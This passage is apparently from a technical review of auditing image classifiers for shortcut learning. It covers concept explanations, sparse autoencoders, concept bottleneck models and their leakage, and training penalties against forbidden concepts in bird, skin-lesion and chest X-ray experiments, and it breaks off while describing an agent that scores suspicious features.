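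Later researchers have been more hopeful about cues that nobody has named. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to score explanations when the cue is unnamed, and argues that some explanations may work. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) looks for sounds that recur in the moments that most affected a classifier's output. A person reviewing these sounds could discover that the classifier used laughter to recognise applause.

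People can't see some medical cues even when they look for them. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) describes earlier work on classifiers that detect Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. The researchers compared heatmaps for the disease with heatmaps for sex and race, and concluded that the classifiers used these traits. They had to name the traits before making the comparison, even though they couldn't point to the visible details involved.

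### The example pictures change the answer

The auditor has to choose pictures to define each concept, and that choice can change the result. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) explained the same scene classifier using two different collections of labelled pictures. With the first collection, the concepts that best explained the answer "hockey arena" included a grandstand, a goal, an ice rink and a scoreboard. With the second, they were "plaything" and "road".

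Of 123 individual neurons, 60 also received very different labels depending on the collection used. Neuron 239, for instance, was labelled a pool-table neuron with one collection and a horse neuron with the other. The researchers then calculated TCAV concept directions for 32 concepts. Within each collection the directions identified their concepts well, but the two directions for the same concept had an average cosine similarity below 0.1, so they were almost at right angles. One likely reason is that the collections differ in content. For example, dogs appear in 12% of the pictures in one and 0.5% in the other.

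Ramaswamy and colleagues advise using example pictures that resemble the model's training data. An auditor could define each concept on the list with two sets of pictures and report only the findings that both sets produce. Ramaswamy and colleagues' experiments with 125 people also suggest keeping the report short. Participants recognised 72% of the relevant concepts in a picture when an explanation used eight concepts, and 57% when it used 32.

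TCAV results also vary because the method compares the concept pictures with random ones. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) found that a different random sample changes both the concept direction and the TCAV score. More pictures make the direction steadier but, according to *α-TCAV* (2026), not necessarily the score. One reason, which the melanoma test suggests, is that a slight change in the direction can flip a score that can only be 0 or 1.

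### Labels supplied by another model

Auditors rarely have enough expert labels, so they often use another model to name components or mark concepts. *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts* (Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues, 2026) tested how accurate such names are. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on networks for tissue slides and satellite pictures, and on a network for computer-generated faces. A large language model that can read images then named each feature from pictures that did and didn't activate it. To test a name, they had the language model use it to predict which new pictures would activate the feature.

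The best average F1 scores were between 67% and 71%, compared with 50% for guessing. For concepts with known names, the language model's names scored 85%, close to the 88% for the correct names. The low scores therefore probably reflect both wrong names and features that don't correspond to any simple concept.

For the tissue slides and satellite pictures, feature names based only on the examples that activated a feature most were less accurate than names based on a wider range. For example, one feature in the tissue slides seemed to represent pale staining but could respond most strongly to slides with no tissue, so a model that saw only those slides might name it "empty slide". SemanticLens describes each neuron by the pictures that activate it most, so its descriptions could be wrong in the same way.

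The melanoma test also depended on model-made labels. Rahman and colleagues checked their second network on 200 pictures from another clinic. It recognised streaks, veil and regressed areas well, but its AUC for telling an atypical pigment network from a typical one was only 0.58. This difference matters to doctors because a typical network is common in harmless moles. The audit's success with "pigment network" therefore doesn't establish that it can detect reliance on the atypical kind.

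### Concepts that occur together

A probe or concept direction can also pick up a different concept that often accompanies the intended one. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *ICON decomposition* with a skin-lesion classifier whose training pictures never showed a microscope lens. They pasted the lens into the pictures used for the audit, mostly alongside melanomas. The more strongly the lens correlated with melanoma in these pictures, the more importance the probe assigned to the lens, up to 12% of the total for all concepts. The classifier couldn't have learned to rely on the lens, so the audit data had created a false alarm.

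Their own method, ICON, examines all the listed concepts together. It measures how much the activations at a layer vary between pictures and divides this variation into shares:

share of concept 1 + ... + share of concept q + share of the diagnosis + unexplained share = 1

If two concepts could account for the same variation, it is attributed to the one more strongly linked to the activations. In the test with the lens, ICON gave the lens less than 1% of the importance assigned to all the concepts. In classifiers trained to use the lens as a shortcut, that share rose to as much as 43%.

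Rane and colleagues also audited a network trained to recognise binge drinkers from brain scans. It was right 60% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. A probe pointed to sex, body-mass index and a history of addiction, among other things, while ICON pointed mainly to sex. When the researchers retrained the network on data in which sex and binge drinking were unrelated, its accuracy fell to 53%. Having less training data may explain some of this drop, but the drop is also consistent with the network having mostly been telling men from women.

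The rule for sharing credit between overlapping concepts is a convention, because the data can't settle which one deserves it. The rule reduces false alarms, but a forbidden concept could go undetected if the credit goes to a permitted one. ICON also assumes that a layer encodes concepts linearly. In a network that estimated age from brain scans, 22% of the variation in the output remained unexplained. This may mean that a concept was missing from the list or that the network encoded a listed one nonlinearly.

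### Do sparse autoencoders help?

Neurons that respond to several concepts are another problem. If a neuron responds to both rulers and irregular borders, an auditor might mark it as valid because of the borders and overlook the rulers, or switch it off and lose both. Sparse autoencoders are meant to prevent this by separating the two concepts.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, using artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic version of the test, some features were much rarer than others. All four types of autoencoder reproduced the activations fairly well, accounting for 71% of their variation. But three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the fourth recovered 43%. The autoencoders found almost only the most common features. This is worrying for an audit, because a dangerous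 shortcut may appear in only a few pictures.

Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on language model activations while holding part of each autoencoder at or near its random starting values. These did almost as well as normal autoencoders on standard tests. For example, on a test of how well a description predicts when a feature is active, they scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for normal ones. A good score on these tests is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the concepts the model uses.

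Results from vision models are somewhat better. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) compared features with concepts that people had marked in photographs of birds and everyday scenes. The researchers also used an image generator to change one thing at a time, such as giving a bird a striped belly, and checked whether the matching features responded. Features from trained autoencoders often did, while those from an untrained one hardly responded. Some concepts had to be matched with small groups of features, because a concept like "striped belly" might be split between a feature for stripes and a feature for bellies. Even then, ordinary probes identified the concepts much better. Larger autoencoders often matched the labels more closely but responded less reliably when the picture changed.

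Retraining an autoencoder can also change what it finds. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites a result by Paulo and Belrose that only about 30% of features recur when the same autoencoder is trained again with a different random seed. Two auditors who each train an autoencoder on the same model could therefore report different unlisted concepts.

For a concept on the list, a probe trained on labelled pictures is usually a better tool than an autoencoder. Autoencoders are more useful for suggesting concepts that nobody has labelled. Fel and colleagues, for example, had a language model pick out suspicious autoencoder features and used them to identify a chest-drain shortcut without any drain labels. An auditor can test a suspicious feature by changing the picture, but shouldn't treat a lack of suspicious features as evidence that the model has no shortcut.

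### One dictionary for several models

Naming thousands of features for every new model would take a lot of work, so some researchers train one set of features, or dictionary, for several models. *SharedSAE* (2026) does this for four language models, so a person can name a feature in one model and use the same name in the other three. In a test with 512 planted concepts, the shared dictionary recovered them better than separate dictionaries did.

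*Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies the idea to vision models, separating shared features, such as clouds and children, from private ones that depend on a particular model. Shared names could save work when an auditor checks many models for the same expected concepts. But a shortcut that only one model has learned might be among its private features, and someone would still have to find and name it.

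Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*, avoid naming internal components altogether. They choose a dictionary of patterns in the input, such as edges at different angles or waves of different lengths. Their method describes each input x as a sum of a few of these patterns d plus a remainder:

x = α₁d₁ + α₂d₂ + ... + remainder

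The numbers α measure how much of each pattern the input contains. Because the method keeps the remainder, the model still receives the original input, and the researchers can calculate how much each pattern contributed to its answer. They can fix one dictionary before seeing any of the models and use it for all of them, even if their architectures are completely different. The method suits heart traces, where doctors already measure the length and shape of waves. It is less suitable for skin lesions, because an irregular border looks different in every picture, so there is no fixed pattern to put in the dictionary.

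## Can a model be built to use only the listed concepts?

So far, nobody can guarantee that a model uses only the listed concepts. Developers can force every answer through a layer with one number for each listed concept, with little or no loss of accuracy on some tasks. But these numbers can carry information unrelated to the concepts they are named after, and a model can learn the wrong meaning for a concept while still giving the right answers. Preventing these problems usually lowers accuracy unless the list is nearly complete.

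### How a concept bottleneck works

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived an older design for use with modern neural networks. A concept bottleneck model has two parts. The first, g, takes the input x and predicts a score for each listed concept. The second, f, receives only these scores and computes the answer:

ŷ = f(g(x))

The layer between g and f omits forbidden concepts such as "ruler". In principle, this makes the list part of the model's design instead of a standard that an auditor applies afterwards. Developers have since built a language model with a concept layer, Steerling-8B.

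Suppose a model grades arthritis in a knee X-ray from 0 to 3 using three concepts, and f is this invented formula:

grade = 0.5 × joint-space narrowing + 0.4 × bone spurs + 0.1 × calcification

If g predicts 2 for narrowing, 2 for bone spurs and 1 for calcification, the grade is 1.0 + 0.8 + 0.1 = 1.9. A radiologist might notice that the supposed bone spurs are an artefact and set that score to 0, which lowers the grade to 1.1. Koh and colleagues call such a correction an intervention. Radiologists can't intervene this way on an ordinary network, because even if a probe can read "bone spurs" from the activations, it is unclear how to change only that concept.

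To train the model, developers need experts' labels for the concepts as well as the correct answers. The concept loss L_C measures how far the scores are from the experts' labels, and the task loss L_Y measures how far the answer is from the correct one. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of combining them:

- **Independent:** g learns to predict the concepts, and f separately learns to compute the answer from the experts' labels.
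- **Sequential:** g learns to predict the concepts first. Then f learns to compute the answer from g's scores, including their mistakes.
- **Joint:** g and f learn together by minimising L_Y + λL_C. If λ is small, the concepts count for little, and the model is close to an ordinary network.

"Concept Bottleneck Models" tests its models on 36,369 knee X-rays with ten concepts, and on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with 112 concepts, such as wing colour.

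| Model | Knees: root-mean-square error in the grade | Birds: share misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

These results were encouraging in 2020 because earlier concept models had been much less accurate than ordinary networks. The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the knee X-rays, probably because radiologists themselves use the ten concepts to assign the grade. Correcting two concepts per X-ray lowered the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3, although the corrections came from the dataset's labels and not from a doctor working with the model.

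Koh and colleagues also pasted each bird species onto its own kind of background for training and shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network misidentified 63% of the birds, while the bottleneck models misidentified 48% to 50%, so the bottleneck reduced reliance on the background. But the bottleneck models still made about twice as many mistakes as on normal photographs, even though "background" was not among the 112 concepts. Some of the pasted pictures may be harder to identify, but the background probably still influenced the concept scores.

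### How a score can carry a hidden cue

Leakage is information about the answer that passes through the bottleneck without being part of the named concepts. Take an invented melanoma model and two moles whose borders are hard to judge. One photograph contains a ruler, and g gives it a score of 0.51 for "irregular border". The other has no ruler, and g gives it 0.49. A dermatologist would read both scores as "can't tell". But f could compute:

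1000 × (border score − 0.5)

This gives +10 for the first photograph and −10 for the second, which the usual conversion turns into melanoma probabilities of 99.995% and 0.005%. The diagnosis depends on the ruler, even though a ruler is not one of the concepts in the bottleneck. Training on the concept labels would do little to prevent this, because moving a score from 0.50 to 0.51 or 0.49 changes the usual concept loss by only about 0.02.

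Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found this kind of leakage in the knee task. They trained models with only one concept in the bottleneck and compared them with a predictor that received the expert's label for that concept. The predictor's error was between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept, while the joint models' error was between 0.44 and 0.50. The joint models must have passed other information about the knee through that single score. The errors of the independent and sequential models were much closer to the predictor's.

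Separate training doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a sequential model to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones using two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They had removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the true concept labels were always "no", and a model using only those labels could only guess. Their model was right 69% of the time. Its score for "is a 4" depends on how much a digit resembles a 4, so the score also carries information about the shapes of other digits.

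Leakage gets worse when the list is missing a concept. In another of their experiments, the answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent concepts were present, but the bottleneck had places for only two. We can work out the best possible AUC from the true labels of those two. Half of the "yes" cases have both concepts and half have exactly one, while half of the "no" cases have exactly one and half have neither. The labels therefore rank a "yes" case above a "no" case unless both have exactly one, which happens in a quarter of pairs and leaves a coin toss:

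AUC = 1 − 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875

The jointly trained model reached 0.999, so its two scores also carried the third concept.

### Attempts to seal the bottleneck

The simplest repair is to round every score to yes or no. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tried this on artificial data in which the concepts revealed nothing about the answer. Models with graded scores were highly accurate, while rounding brought accuracy down to about 50%, as it should. Rounding would also hide the difference between scores of 0.91 and 0.93, but it would turn 0.51 into "yes" and 0.49 into "no", so information about the ruler in the example above would still get through. Mahinpei and colleagues found that a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together carry a surprising amount of information.

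Mahinpei and colleagues also tested concept whitening, which rotates a layer's activations so that each named concept lies along its own axis, and removes the correlations between axes. But one number can still be predictable from another when the two are uncorrelated. If one is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and the other is its square, their correlation is zero, but the first determines the second. In a test with the concepts "is a 1", "is a 2" and "is a 3", they could predict any of the three from any part of the whitened representation.

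*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) proposes a stricter fix. During training, a helper network tries to predict each concept's score from the concept's label alone, and the training objective penalises whatever it can't predict. If this worked perfectly, the score for "irregular border" would contain only whether the mole has one, and no information about a ruler. This treats the list as a limit on what the model can use, so the model also loses any useful sign that the experts forgot to include.

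### Concepts read from the wrong part of the picture

A score can also match the experts' labels for the wrong reason. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025) covered parts of bird photographs and measured how much the concept scores changed. Covering the relevant part, such as the tail for "tail colour", changed a score by 0.113 on average, compared with 0.107 for an unrelated part. In one example, the model could still predict the colour of a tail that was completely covered.

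The labels may be partly responsible. Koh and colleagues had cleaned up the bird data by majority vote, giving every bird of a species the same concept labels. A network that recognises the species can then predict the tail colour correctly without detecting the tail. Such a network infers the concepts from the species, which reverses the intended order.

The problem also appears when a shortcut wouldn't help the model. Raman and colleagues made pictures with several positions, each containing an independently chosen triangle or square. All the networks identified the shapes perfectly. Yet the researchers could change a concept's score by at least 0.4 on average, and by 0.9 or more in the deepest networks, by deliberately altering only pixels outside the relevant position. Such alterations rarely occur in ordinary photographs, so the experiment shows that those pixels can influence a score,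 but not that they usually do.

Two newer designs that represent each concept by many numbers were less sensitive to these alterations. But on bird photographs, one of them changed its scores by only 0.008 when the relevant part was missing and 0.007 when an unrelated part was missing, so its low sensitivity isn't evidence that it used the relevant part. More varied training data helped more clearly, because when networks were trained on more combinations of concepts, their score for one concept depended less on the others.

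A melanoma model can score high accuracy on "irregular border" without detecting irregular borders. If most photos of irregular moles in the dataset include a ruler and most photos of regular moles don't, the concept predictor g could learn to detect the ruler and predict an irregular border from it. To catch this, developers would need pictures of irregular moles without rulers and regular moles with them.

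### Right answers from wrong concepts

Some developers replace f with a fixed logical rule. For a self-driving car, the rule might be "stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian". The network learns to detect red lights and pedestrians, but often only from examples labelled "stop" or "go". In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) studied a failure of such models that they call a reasoning shortcut. For example, the network might classify every pedestrian as a red light. The car still stops whenever it should, so the model obeys the rule and gets every training label right.

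Their formula for counting such shortcuts shows how little the rule constrains the concepts a network learns. There are four possible situations: neither a red light nor a pedestrian, only a red light, only a pedestrian, or both. The network has to output "neither" correctly, or the car would stop for no reason. In each of the other three situations, it can output any of the three combinations that mean "stop". That makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways to get every stop-or-go decision right, only one of which also gets the concepts right.

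The mistake becomes dangerous when someone reuses the concepts. If engineers put the network in an ambulance that is allowed to ignore red lights in an emergency, it could drive into pedestrians.

Marconato and colleagues found the same problem with real dashcam pictures, which had labels for 21 concepts and four actions, such as stopping or turning left. A model trained without concept labels had an F1 score of 71.4 out of 100 for the actions but only 39.4 for the concepts. Adding concept labels raised the concept score to 60.5 but lowered the action score to 68.2, so a developer who compared only the action scores would have chosen the model that was worse at predicting concepts.

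An ordinary concept bottleneck also learns f, which leaves even more room for error. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) counts the shortcuts for a model that must classify the sum of two handwritten digits from 0 to 4 as odd or even. There are 64 when the rule of addition is built in, and about 100,000 when the model must learn the rule as well.

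They then trained bottleneck models on pairs of digits from 0 to 9, leaving out every pair with an even digit followed by an odd one. The models were almost always right on the kinds of pairs in the training data. On the omitted pairs, a model without concept labels had an F1 score of 0.01 out of 1. Labelling every digit raised this to only 0.40, because f could still learn a wrong rule from correct concepts. The score reached 0.97 only when the researchers also trained f directly on the true digits and their correct answers.

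So a developer who wants a model to follow a concept list has to supply more than the concepts' names. In their overview *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) point out that ruling out every shortcut with concept labels may require examples of every combination of concepts. Just 20 yes-or-no concepts have more than a million combinations. Another option, which needs fewer labels, is to give the network a few labelled examples of each concept and train it to judge new pictures by their similarity to those examples. This prevented shortcuts in several simple tasks, but in the driving task, neither this method nor full concept labels did.

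The overview also describes a program that estimates the number of shortcuts before anyone trains a model, using only the rule, the concepts and the combinations that occur in the data. This could be a useful check on a concept list, since a high count would indicate that the data can't separate the listed concepts. Developers can also train several models and compare their concept scores. If equally accurate models identify different concepts in the same picture, at least some of them have probably learned the wrong meanings.

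### What a short list costs

A bottleneck that passes on nothing but the listed concepts is accurate only if those concepts are enough for the task. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) reduced the list for the bird task to 22 concepts. A strict, independently trained bottleneck then identified only 48% of the birds. Adding 500 unnamed channels, which g could fill with any useful information, raised accuracy to 73%.

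Such channels usually make corrections less effective, because f can rely on the unnamed channels instead of the corrected concept. Espinosa Zarlenga added a term to the training objective that rewards the model for answering correctly when all the named concepts have their true values. With this term, corrections improved the answers again. The named concepts also kept their importance. On average, 4.3 of the five inputs with the largest weights for each species were the same as in the strict model.

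Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it supplies information the list lacks and still lets a user correct each named concept. This is a good argument for a bird guide but a much weaker one for a list meant to keep something out, because the extra 25 percentage points of accuracy came from information that the 22 concepts didn't contain. That information could be the shape of a beak or the branch behind the bird. The paper accepts that shortcuts are a legitimate concern but sets them aside as a general problem of neural networks. When a model has unnamed channels, the list describes some of what the model uses but no longer limits it to the listed concepts.

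Developers can also add the concepts after training. They find a direction in the finished network for each listed concept, then train a new f on the resulting scores. Experts can still write the list in advance, and they only need to supply example pictures of each concept rather than label the whole training set. But the network has already learned whatever shortcuts were in its training data, and the scores are computed from its activations, so they may reflect those shortcuts. Some versions also add unnamed channels to recover accuracy.

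Asking a language model for the concepts saves the experts' time too, but the results can be odd. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) found that lists generated for skin lesions included "warm to the touch" and "medical report". They also tested a method that assigns each concept to certain bird species and looks for it only in pictures of those species. When they replaced the concepts with random words, the model was still nearly as accurate as an ordinary network, even though it used only one or two words per prediction. If a word counts as present only in pictures of one species, learning the word is almost the same as learning the species, so such a list doesn't constrain the model as a specification should.

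### Taking the concepts from the model

De Santis and his colleagues at MIT and the Politecnico di Milano argue that concepts chosen in advance may be too weak for the task or impossible to learn from the data. They also point out that a model may know things that experts don't, as AlphaZero did in chess. Their method therefore starts with an ordinary trained network:

1. A sparse autoencoder breaks the network's activations into features.
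2. GPT-4.1, a language model that can read images, names each feature after comparing ten pictures that activate it with ten that don't.
3. The same language model marks each concept as present or absent in up to 1,000 pictures.
4. The researchers train a concept layer on these labels, and then a simple f that gives most concepts no weight.

Naming and labelling cost about $0.16 per concept, or less than $12 for the 73 concepts in the skin-lesion model. To limit leakage, the researchers adjusted f until an average of five concepts accounted for at least 95% of the contributions to a category's score. Engineers Ireland describes this as a restriction to five concepts per prediction, but it is an average and leaves a remainder. The table gives the accuracy at this setting:

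| Task | Ordinary network | Best earlier concept model | Concepts taken from the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 76.7% | 69.1% | 73.7% |
| Skin lesions | 79.4% | 64.6% | 72.8% |
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 62.2% | 72.2% |

The new method recovers much of the lost accuracy, but the gap is still almost seven percentage points for skin lesions, which is a lot for a medical test. Allowing more concepts per prediction narrows the gap, but some of the accuracy gained this way is leakage, because random words did about as well as real concepts on the bird task when ten or more were allowed.

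With this method, the concept list describes what the network learned instead of specifying what it should learn. If the original network relied on rulers, the autoencoder might well find a ruler feature, and "ruler" would become one of the model's listed concepts. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) adds a filter to a similar method by asking a language model to give low scores to shortcuts such as the background. This again rules out some concepts, but the language model chooses which ones, after the network has learned them.

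*Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) combines a user's list of concepts with the features a sparse autoencoder learns. The method adds any listed concepts that those features don't already cover. The list is therefore a minimum, because the model has a place for every listed concept but also keeps features that nobody listed.

A dermatologist could easily find unlisted concepts by comparing the 73 extracted concepts with a list written beforehand. Deleting "ruler" would not make the model safe, though, because the concept layer would still take its input from the activations of a network that had learned about rulers, and that information could leak through the "irregular border" concept. De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that there is no systematic way to tell whether a concept layer has learned its concepts as intended. Developers would still have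 to paste rulers into test pictures and see whether the diagnosis changes.

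## Can training stop a model from relying on a forbidden concept?

Training can greatly reduce a model's reliance on a forbidden concept if developers can name the concept and collect examples with and without it. They add a training penalty that grows as the model's answer becomes more sensitive to the concept. This worked very well on bird photographs with misleading backgrounds and helped in a small test on chest X-rays with drains. Most of the evidence comes from one company with a commercial interest in the method. Training against a detector for a concept can also make the detector less reliable.

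### Penalising the wrong evidence

A concept bottleneck changes the design of the network. A penalty leaves the design alone and makes some solutions more costly during training.

In an early version by Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, an expert marks the parts of each picture that the classifier should ignore. For every marked pixel, the training program calculates how much the classifier's output would change if the pixel changed slightly. It then minimises:

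total loss = errors in the answers + λ × sum of (sensitivity to each marked pixel)²

λ sets the weight of the penalty. Ross and colleagues penalized sensitivity to irrelevant pixels instead of rewarding sensitivity to relevant ones, because a classifier that gives its answer a high probability may barely react to small changes anywhere in the picture.

The researchers tested the penalty on handwritten digits. In each training picture, they put a small grey square in a random corner and tied its shade to the digit, so that a 0 always had a square of shade 255 and a 7 had one of shade 80. In the test pictures, the shade was random. An ordinary network was right on 99.6% of the training pictures but only 55% of the test pictures. When the researchers marked the squares and penalised sensitivity to them, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the same level the network reaches on normal digits.

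A developer could mark rulers and ink in the same way, though someone would have to outline them in the pictures. In one of the paper's simpler tests, the penalty required marks on about 1,000 pictures, or 5% of the data, but only 50 when every training step included some marked pictures. Nobody can outline a patient's race in an X-ray, because it has no particular location. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that marks are hard to specify when individual pixels have no meaning.

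When nobody knows which pixels to mark, researchers can train one network, find the pixels it is most sensitive to, and train a second network with a penalty for sensitivity to those pixels. Repeating this gives several networks that use different evidence, and an expert can choose among them. On the digits, the second network ignored the grey squares well enough to match normal accuracy, but a later one started using them again.

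### From pixels to concepts

Fel and colleagues apply the penalty to concepts inside the network instead of pixels. Their work is part of a programme that Goodfire calls intentional design, which aims to control what a model learns from each training example. In Goodfire's example, a model trained on many texts that solve maths problems in the style of a pirate gets better at maths and also starts talking like a pirate. A developer may want only the improvement in maths.

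In practice, Fel and colleagues replace their limit on rule-breaking with a penalty:

L(θ) = R(θ) + λω(θ)

As before, R is the task loss and ω measures how badly the model θ breaks the rule. To calculate ω for a rule against reliance, they take the activations z at some layer and the score s(z) that the second part of the network computes from them, such as the score for "melanoma". They also need a concept direction v for the forbidden concept. The simplest measure of reliance is

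ν = ∇s(z) · v

which is the rate of change that TCAV also uses. TCAV counts only how often it is positive, but here its size matters. The violation ω is the average of ν² over the training examples, so the penalty discourages the concept from pushing the score either up or down.

Fel and colleagues tried seven such measures. One of them, Gradient × Input, multiplies the rate of change by the strength of the concept in the example. Another, Shuffle, replaces that strength with the one from a different example and records how much the score changes. For the résumé screener, Shuffle gives one applicant's activations another applicant's gender value and checks whether the score stays the same.

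The measures are easiest to understand when the second part of the network is linear, with the score

s(z) = w · z + b

where w is a list of weights and b is a constant. Moving the activations a distance t along v changes this score by t × (w · v). If w · v = 0, no movement along v changes the score. If w · v is anything else, every movement does. So the score ignores the concept direction exactly when the weights are orthogonal to it, meaning at right angles.

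Fel and colleagues prove that for a linear score on fixed activations that vary along v, all seven penalties equal c(w · v)², where the positive constant c depends on the measure. If some of the best solutions to the task have w · v = 0, then for any positive λ, exactly those solutions minimize the penalized loss. If the forbidden concept carries information that nothing else does, as surgical ink may, none of the best solutions has w · v = 0.

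### An example in two dimensions

Suppose a network describes each photograph of a bird by two numbers. The first is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird. The second is +1 for a background of water and −1 for land. The score is

s = w₁ × bird + w₂ × background

and should be +1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds. In the training pictures, every waterbird is on water and every landbird is on land. Any weights that add up to 1 therefore fit the training data perfectly. The direction for "background" is v = (0, 1), so w · v = w₂ and the simplest penalty is w₂².

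| Weights (bird, background) | Score for a waterbird on water | Score for a waterbird on land | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | −1 | 1 |

Ordinary training that starts from weights of zero ends at (0.5, 0.5), because the two numbers are always equal in the training data, so both weights grow at the same rate. This classifier can't label a waterbird on land. With the penalty, only (1, 0) gives a total loss of zero.

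In this example, the penalty can miss reliance on the background if the developer gets the direction slightly wrong. Suppose the estimated direction is (−0.6, 0.8) instead of (0, 1). The penalty is then zero for the weights (4/7, 3/7), which also fit the training data perfectly, even though almost half of the weight is still on the background. With these weights, the classifier gives a waterbird on land a score of only 1/7.

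There are several ways to estimate a concept's direction, and the choice matters in practice. A probe is trained to find the direction in which the concept is easiest to detect, which can differ from the direction in which the activations move when the concept changes. The difference between the average activations with and without the concept estimates the second direction. In one experiment with birds, Fel and colleagues reached a worst-group accuracy of about 90% with the difference of averages and about 80% with a probe's direction. A direction that is good for detecting a concept on the list is therefore not necessarily the best one for enforcing the list.

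### Birds on the wrong background

Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy on the group of pictures it classifies worst. This experiment had four groups, one for each combination of bird class and background. For training, Fel and colleagues pasted 2,066 birds onto backgrounds that always matched their class, as in the two-dimensional example. They tested the classifiers on 256 other birds, each shown once on land and once on water.

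The starting model was DINOv2, a large general-purpose image network, and training could change all of its weights. Ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of 51.6%. Applying the penalties to the last layer raised it to between 93% and 97.7%, depending on the measure, and applying them to a middle layer raised it to between 85.9% and 93.8%. Heatmaps of the ordinary classifier spread over the background, while those of a classifier trained with a penalty concentrated on the bird.

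Nothing in the training labels could separate bird from background, so the researchers found the direction using 64 birds, each shown on both backgrounds. They didn't need to label these birds as waterbirds or landbirds. This is much less work than collecting a balanced training set, but it requires pairs that differ only in the forbidden concept. Such pairs are easy to make when a bird can be pasted onto a new background, but hard to make for X-rays, where both images would have to show the same patient and differ only in the hospital.

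The network could also keep representing the background, because the rule banned only relying on it. With three of the measures, a detector fitted before training could still tell land from water almost perfectly. With the most accurate penalties, both that detector and a new one did little better than chance. The network had apparently stopped encoding the background, which is more than the rule requires.

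### Rules with conditions

Fel and colleagues enforce conditional entries by applying the penalty only when a given context is present. Both the context and the concept to ignore are features that a sparse autoencoder found in the network, so nobody has to label pictures for the rule.

One rule required a classifier to recognise English springer spaniels by the tongue if it was visible and otherwise by the ears. Before training with the rule, the classifier's heatmaps spread over the dog's head. Afterwards, they concentrated on the tongue when it was visible and on the ears when it wasn't.

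The researchers also covered parts of the pictures, which gives better evidence of reliance than a heatmap. One golf-ball classifier was trained to rely on the tee if there was one, and otherwise on the ball. When the picture had a tee, covering the tee lowered the golf-ball score by about 27%, while covering the ball lowered it by about 7%. For a second classifier, trained to rely on the ball, the score fell by about 50% when the ball was covered and didn't fall when the tee was covered. When there was no tee, the two classifiers behaved alike.

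Another rule made the classifier recognise golf balls by a watermark whenever a picture had one, and this worked just as well. The method enforces whatever the list contains, so it can't correct a bad list.

In the sample list for skin lesions, the entry on redness would fit this form if the network had separate features for redness inside and outside the lesion. The ruler entry would be harder to fit, because a penalty can treat a ruler's scale and its presence differently only if the network represents them along different directions.

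### Chest drains

The medical experiment involved detecting collapsed lungs, a task on which earlier models had learned to detect the chest drain instead of the disease. Fel and colleagues used CheXpert, a public collection of 224,316 chest X-rays. They chose 1,152 for training, half showing both a collapsed lung and a drain and half showing neither, so that the drain predicted the diagnosis perfectly. They trained only a linear classifier, using activations from a fixed network that had already been trained on X-rays.

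The classifier reached a worst-group accuracy of 33.3% with ordinary training and 56.0% when trained on balanced data. Penalising reliance on the drain direction, which was found from labelled X-rays, closed most of that gap. Penalising eight directions at once closed it completely in several cases, and some classifiers scored higher than the one trained on balanced data.

These results are encouraging but imprecise. The test set had 100 patients, 25 in each group, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by four percentage points. An accuracy of 56% means 14 correct answers out of 25, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 37% to 73%. The test is far too small to show that a penalty works better than balanced data. The penalty removed much of the harm done by the shortcut, but it couldn't supply medical knowledge that the classifier had never learned. Even the repaired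 classifiers were of little use for patients in the worst group, since guessing would be right half the time.

### Letting an agent find the shortcut

Fel and colleagues also tried to find the forbidden concept without naming it. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 12,288 features on the network's activations and kept the 120 features that best separated X-rays with and without a collapsed lung. Claude Opus 5.5, a language model that can read images, then scored each feature from 0 to 10 for how suspicious it was, based on the five training X-rays that activated it most.

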